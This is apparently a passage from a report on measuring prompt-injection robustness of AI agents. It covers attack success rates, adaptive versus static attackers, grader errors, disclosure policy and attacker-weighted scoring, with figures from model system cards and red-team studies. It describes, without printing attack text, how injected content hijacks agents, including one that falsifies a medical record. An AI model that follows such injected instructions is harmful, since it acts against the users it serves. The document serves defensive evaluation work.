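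The trials have to be independent. An evaluator who makes ten attempts in each of ten scenarios also has 100 trials. But if the attempts in a scenario always have the same result, there are only ten independent trials, and the upper bound is 26%.

The bound also applies only to the tested attack and to scenarios like those tested. In the DeepMind study, for example, attacks by Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash never succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon in 100 scenarios, but a stronger attacker succeeded in 13.

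Carlini and colleagues point out that random testing can miss rare failures. If a system fails on one in a billion inputs, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, but an attacker who searches for it may find it much sooner. A persistent attacker's failure to break a defense is therefore better evidence of security than a large random sample with no failures, even though nobody can attach an exact confidence level to it.

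### Usefulness, false alarms and the static score

A defense can achieve a low ASR by disrupting ordinary work, so the evaluator must measure usefulness at the same settings that produced the ASR. Suppose a detector has a strict setting with an ASR of 5% and false alarms on 10% of harmless emails, and a loose setting with an ASR of 30% and false alarms on 0.5%. Advertising a 5% ASR and 0.5% false alarms would be misleading because neither setting achieves both. Carlini and colleagues ask for a curve that shows the tradeoff at every threshold.

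The detector at its loose setting blocks 0.5% of harmless emails. If one email in 10,000 contains an injection, it blocks about 50 harmless emails for every injection that arrives.

*Gandalf the Red*, a study based on a public game that collected 279,000 attacks, found that defenses built into the model, such as protective prompts, can make an application less useful without blocking any requests. Besides counting blocked messages, evaluators should therefore check whether the agent finishes its users' tasks and how well.

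Safeguards against other threats can also have hidden side effects. paddo reports that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, although the models have the same weights. Anthropic attributed the gap to cybersecurity safeguards that interfered with unrelated tasks.

The last item is the gap between static and adaptive ASR. Both rates should come from the same scenarios, with and without the defense. A jump from 2% to 40% suggests that the defense mostly recognizes known attacks. A small gap is harder to interpret, because it may mean that the defense is good or that the adaptation was poor. If the adaptive attack does worse than the static one, the evaluator should suspect a problem with the adaptive attack.

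### Current reports from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI

Anthropic publishes a system card, a document on safety and capabilities, with each major model. Recent cards often state the number of attempts, whether the attacker adapts and which safeguards are on. In the February 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 4.6, automated attacks on a computer-use agent with every safeguard on succeeded 8% of the time on the first attempt and 50% with unlimited attempts. The card for Claude Opus 4.8 gives an adaptive attacker's ASR against a browser agent as 31.5% without safeguards and 0.5% with them. Each pair is much more useful than either number alone. For example, a customer who runs Opus 4.8 without the safeguards can see that the 0.5% doesn't apply.

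Some attack success rates (ASRs) are easy to misread without their units. Digital Applied (2026) lists an adaptive ASR in coding of 0.41% for Claude Fable 5 and 2.09% for Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario. If 0.41% is the share of scenarios in which an attack succeeded within 200 attempts, Fable 5 is very hard to hijack. If it is the share of attempts that succeeded, and each attempt had the same independent chance, an attacker with 200 attempts would succeed in 56% of scenarios against Fable 5 and 98.5% against Opus 4.8. Successes usually cluster in a few weak scenarios, so the real figures would be lower, but the two readings would still differ widely.

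The same problem affects competitions. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Zou describes a competition with one policy violation for every 25 chats and an ASR of 100%. Both figures can be right, because the first is measured per chat and the second is the share of targets that somebody eventually beat.

*Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute tested the model in 19 scenarios. The attack success rate was 0.1% with one attempt and still near zero with 100. Including the rate at 100 attempts makes the result far more informative, but 19 scenarios is a small sample. Even if an attacker failed in all of them, the 95% upper bound on the share of similar scenarios where they could succeed would be about 15%.

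Comparing releases also requires care. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a Gray Swan prompt injection benchmark, but judged it broadly comparable to its predecessors against attacks on agents overall. Anthropic based its finding that Sonnet 5 was more resistant partly on a new benchmark. A new benchmark is fine if the older model takes it too, but comparing the models' scores on different tests would tell readers little. Anthropic tested prompt injection again for the September 2026 release, and *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the release's card, describes the result as an improvement. Readers need to know the attacker and budget to judge how large the improvement is.

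Results for Google's Gemini models show how much the choice of test matters. Kurakin and colleagues, citing Google's October 2026 safety report, write that recent Gemini models have an ASR below 1% on attacks replayed from the Gray Swan competition. A month later, Kurakin and colleagues' own adaptive attack reached 34% on Gemini 4 Argon. The scenarios and the attacker's goals also differed, so these figures don't cleanly measure the gap between static and adaptive attacks. Still, a reader who saw only the first figure could think the problem was nearly solved.

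Their study can also serve as a trial of the standard. Its result for Gemini 4 Argon would look like this:

| Item | Entry for Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|
| System | Model without its outer defenses; 100 scenarios |
| Attacker access | Actions and partial scores; reasoning hidden |
| Budget | 320 attempts per scenario by 16 agents |
| Attacker and date | Gemini 4 Argon with prepared strategies, November 2026 |
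| Highest ASR | 34%, still rising |
| ASR by budget | 13% at 150 attempts, 34% at 320 |
| Cost per success | Not reported |
| Usefulness and false alarms | Not reported |
| Static ASR on the same scenarios | Not reported |

The researchers tested the model alone, so the missing usefulness score matters less here than it would for an added defense. The missing cost figure matters more, because readers can't tell whether 320 attempts by sixteen agents running on a leading model would be cheap or expensive compared with the value of a target.

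OpenAI's GPT-Red study meets part of the standard by separating replayed human attacks, new attacks by a trained model, and attacks held out of training. But for its replica of the Gray Swan competition, it gives only average success rates, not a curve of success rate by number of attempts.

According to the security company Penligent, OpenAI's March 2026 guidance advises developers to limit the damage a manipulated agent can do. An attack success rate (ASR) doesn't measure that damage, so a report should also list the attacker's goals and the harm each would cause. A 5% ASR for stealing passwords is a more serious risk than a 5% ASR for changing a calendar entry.

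### Errors by automated graders

Small attack success rates (ASRs) are only as reliable as the program that grades the runs. If the grader wrongly marks 1% of harmless runs as successful attacks, a perfect defense will appear to have an ASR of 1%, and a difference between 0.4% and 0.8% may be due entirely to grading errors.

Rando and colleagues describe several ways that a language model can fail as a judge, besides being manipulated by the attack itself. It may count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack. A defense may also use a filter similar to the judge. In the extreme case, the defense uses the same judge as its filter, blocks everything the judge would flag, and gets a perfect score by construction.

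Checks written in ordinary code avoid some of these problems, but they can be too strict. The DeepMind grader requires nearly exact details, so if an injection makes the agent record a wrong heart rate other than the one the attacker wanted, the grader counts the attack as a failure even though the user's medical record is now false.

Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand, which removes false successes but can't reveal missed ones. An evaluator should also check a sample of the runs marked as failures. Suppose a grader marks 10 of 100 runs as successes, and a person confirms 8 of them. The person then reads 30 of the other 90 runs and finds one success that the grader missed. That suggests about three missed successes among the 90, so the corrected ASR is about 11%. The estimate is rough because it depends on a single missed case, but it gives readers some idea of the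 error.

### Secret attackers and standard attackers

Adaptive results are hard to compare because the best attackers are private. Kurakin and colleagues say that when a new model comes out, researchers can reproduce almost none of the published adaptive attacks on it, since most teams withhold their code or attacking models for fear of misuse. The only open and reproducible attack they found, from the Prompt Siren framework, succeeded in only 2 of 80 scenarios in their test. An outside researcher who relied on it would get a low attack success rate more because the attack is weak than because the model is strong.

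Kurakin and colleagues list two resistance rates, 11% and 17%, for what appears to be the same test of Gemini 3.8 Flash attacking Gemini 3.6 Flash, and they don't explain the difference. Chance alone could produce a gap that large between two runs of a random search on 100 scenarios. Evaluators should repeat the whole search, not just retest the attack texts it produced, and report how much the results vary.

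This is a serious objection to ranking defenses from different papers by their adaptive ASR. It doesn't justify going back to static tests, which are easy to reproduce but don't measure how well a defense resists attackers who adapt to it. A better answer is for an independent body to keep strong attackers private and run them on every provider's models under the same budget. Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute already do some of this. Providers can also run each new attacker on their older models, so that readers can tell a better defense from a weaker attack. Google says it tests both past and current versions of Gemini.

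A shared attacker creates another problem, because developers will train against it. Carlini and colleagues warn that testing with the attack used in training is likely to overstate robustness, even if that attack was the strongest one available before training. Google's experience with Gemini 2.5 shows that a model can remain weak even against the attacker it was trained on. If a model did score well against that attacker, the score would be difficult to interpret.

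Evaluators can reduce this problem by using two attackers. A fixed public attacker lets readers compare results over time, and a private one that changes regularly shows whether improvements against the public attacker carry over to other attacks. If a new model's ASR falls from 40% to 5% against the public attacker but only from 50% to 45% against the private one, the developer has mostly learned to beat the public attacker. The developer should get only summary results from the private attacker, since detailed feedback would let it train against that one too.

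### How much to disclose

Publishing a detailed report could help attackers. They could use a table of results by scenario to choose which product to attack and what to ask it for, and the cost per success to judge whether an attack was worth the trouble.

Evaluators can publish most of what the standard requires without helping attackers much. Attackers gain little from learning that a test allowed 320 attempts or that the agent completed 91% of its tasks. Working attack text and details of unfixed weaknesses are dangerous to publish, so evaluators can send these to the provider first and publish totals in the meantime. Once the provider has fixed a weakness, evaluators can release the results by scenario.

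A fix often doesn't stop a reworded attack, so some risk remains. But keeping the whole report secret would leave customers to choose products by static scores, and attackers with an account could still run their own tests.

### When to weight the score by likely attackers

Worst-case scores ignore the fact that most attackers may be unskilled. Suppose defense G stops nearly all copied attacks, with an ASR of 1%, but loses to adaptive ones 90% of the time. Defense H has ASRs of 5% and 40%. H has the better worst case. If a share s of attacks is adaptive, the expected ASRs are:

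G: 1% × (1 − s) + 90% × s

H: 5% × (1 − s) + 40% × s

Defense G has the lower expected attack success rate (ASR) when fewer than about 7.4% of attacks are adaptive. An operator who finds one adaptive attack per 100 in its logs would suffer fewer successful attacks with G, but would pick the other defense if it relied on the worst-case score.

Three facts about attackers can reverse this. First, skilled attackers tend to choose valuable targets, so their attacks may do more damage. If a successful adaptive attack does 100 times as much damage as a copied one, G is the better choice only when fewer than about one attack in 1,250 is adaptive. Second, attackers may change their methods in response to the defense, so we can't use logs from the old defense to predict the mix of adaptive and copied attacks under G. Third, once a skilled attacker publishes a text that beats G, unskilled attackers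 can copy it, and the 1% ASR no longer applies to them.

A weighted score is therefore the better guide when an operator has good data on attackers, their methods change slowly, and each success does limited damage that the operator can undo. A shop whose assistant can issue refunds of up to $20 might fit this description, and could reasonably choose the defense with the lowest expected loss, including the loss from annoying honest customers. *Gandalf the Red* provides a framework for this kind of calculation that models attackers and legitimate users separately and weighs security against usability. Quantal response is another way to build the mix of attackers, and it varies how reliably they find the best option.

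The same shop would still want the adaptive ASR, because it shows what could happen if one customer found a trick and posted it online. Weighting works poorly for an email assistant that can forward password resets, because its provider rarely knows who the attackers are and a single successful attack can expose a user's other accounts. The weights would mostly be guesses, so the provider should choose the defense whose highest adaptive ASR within a realistic budget is lowest.
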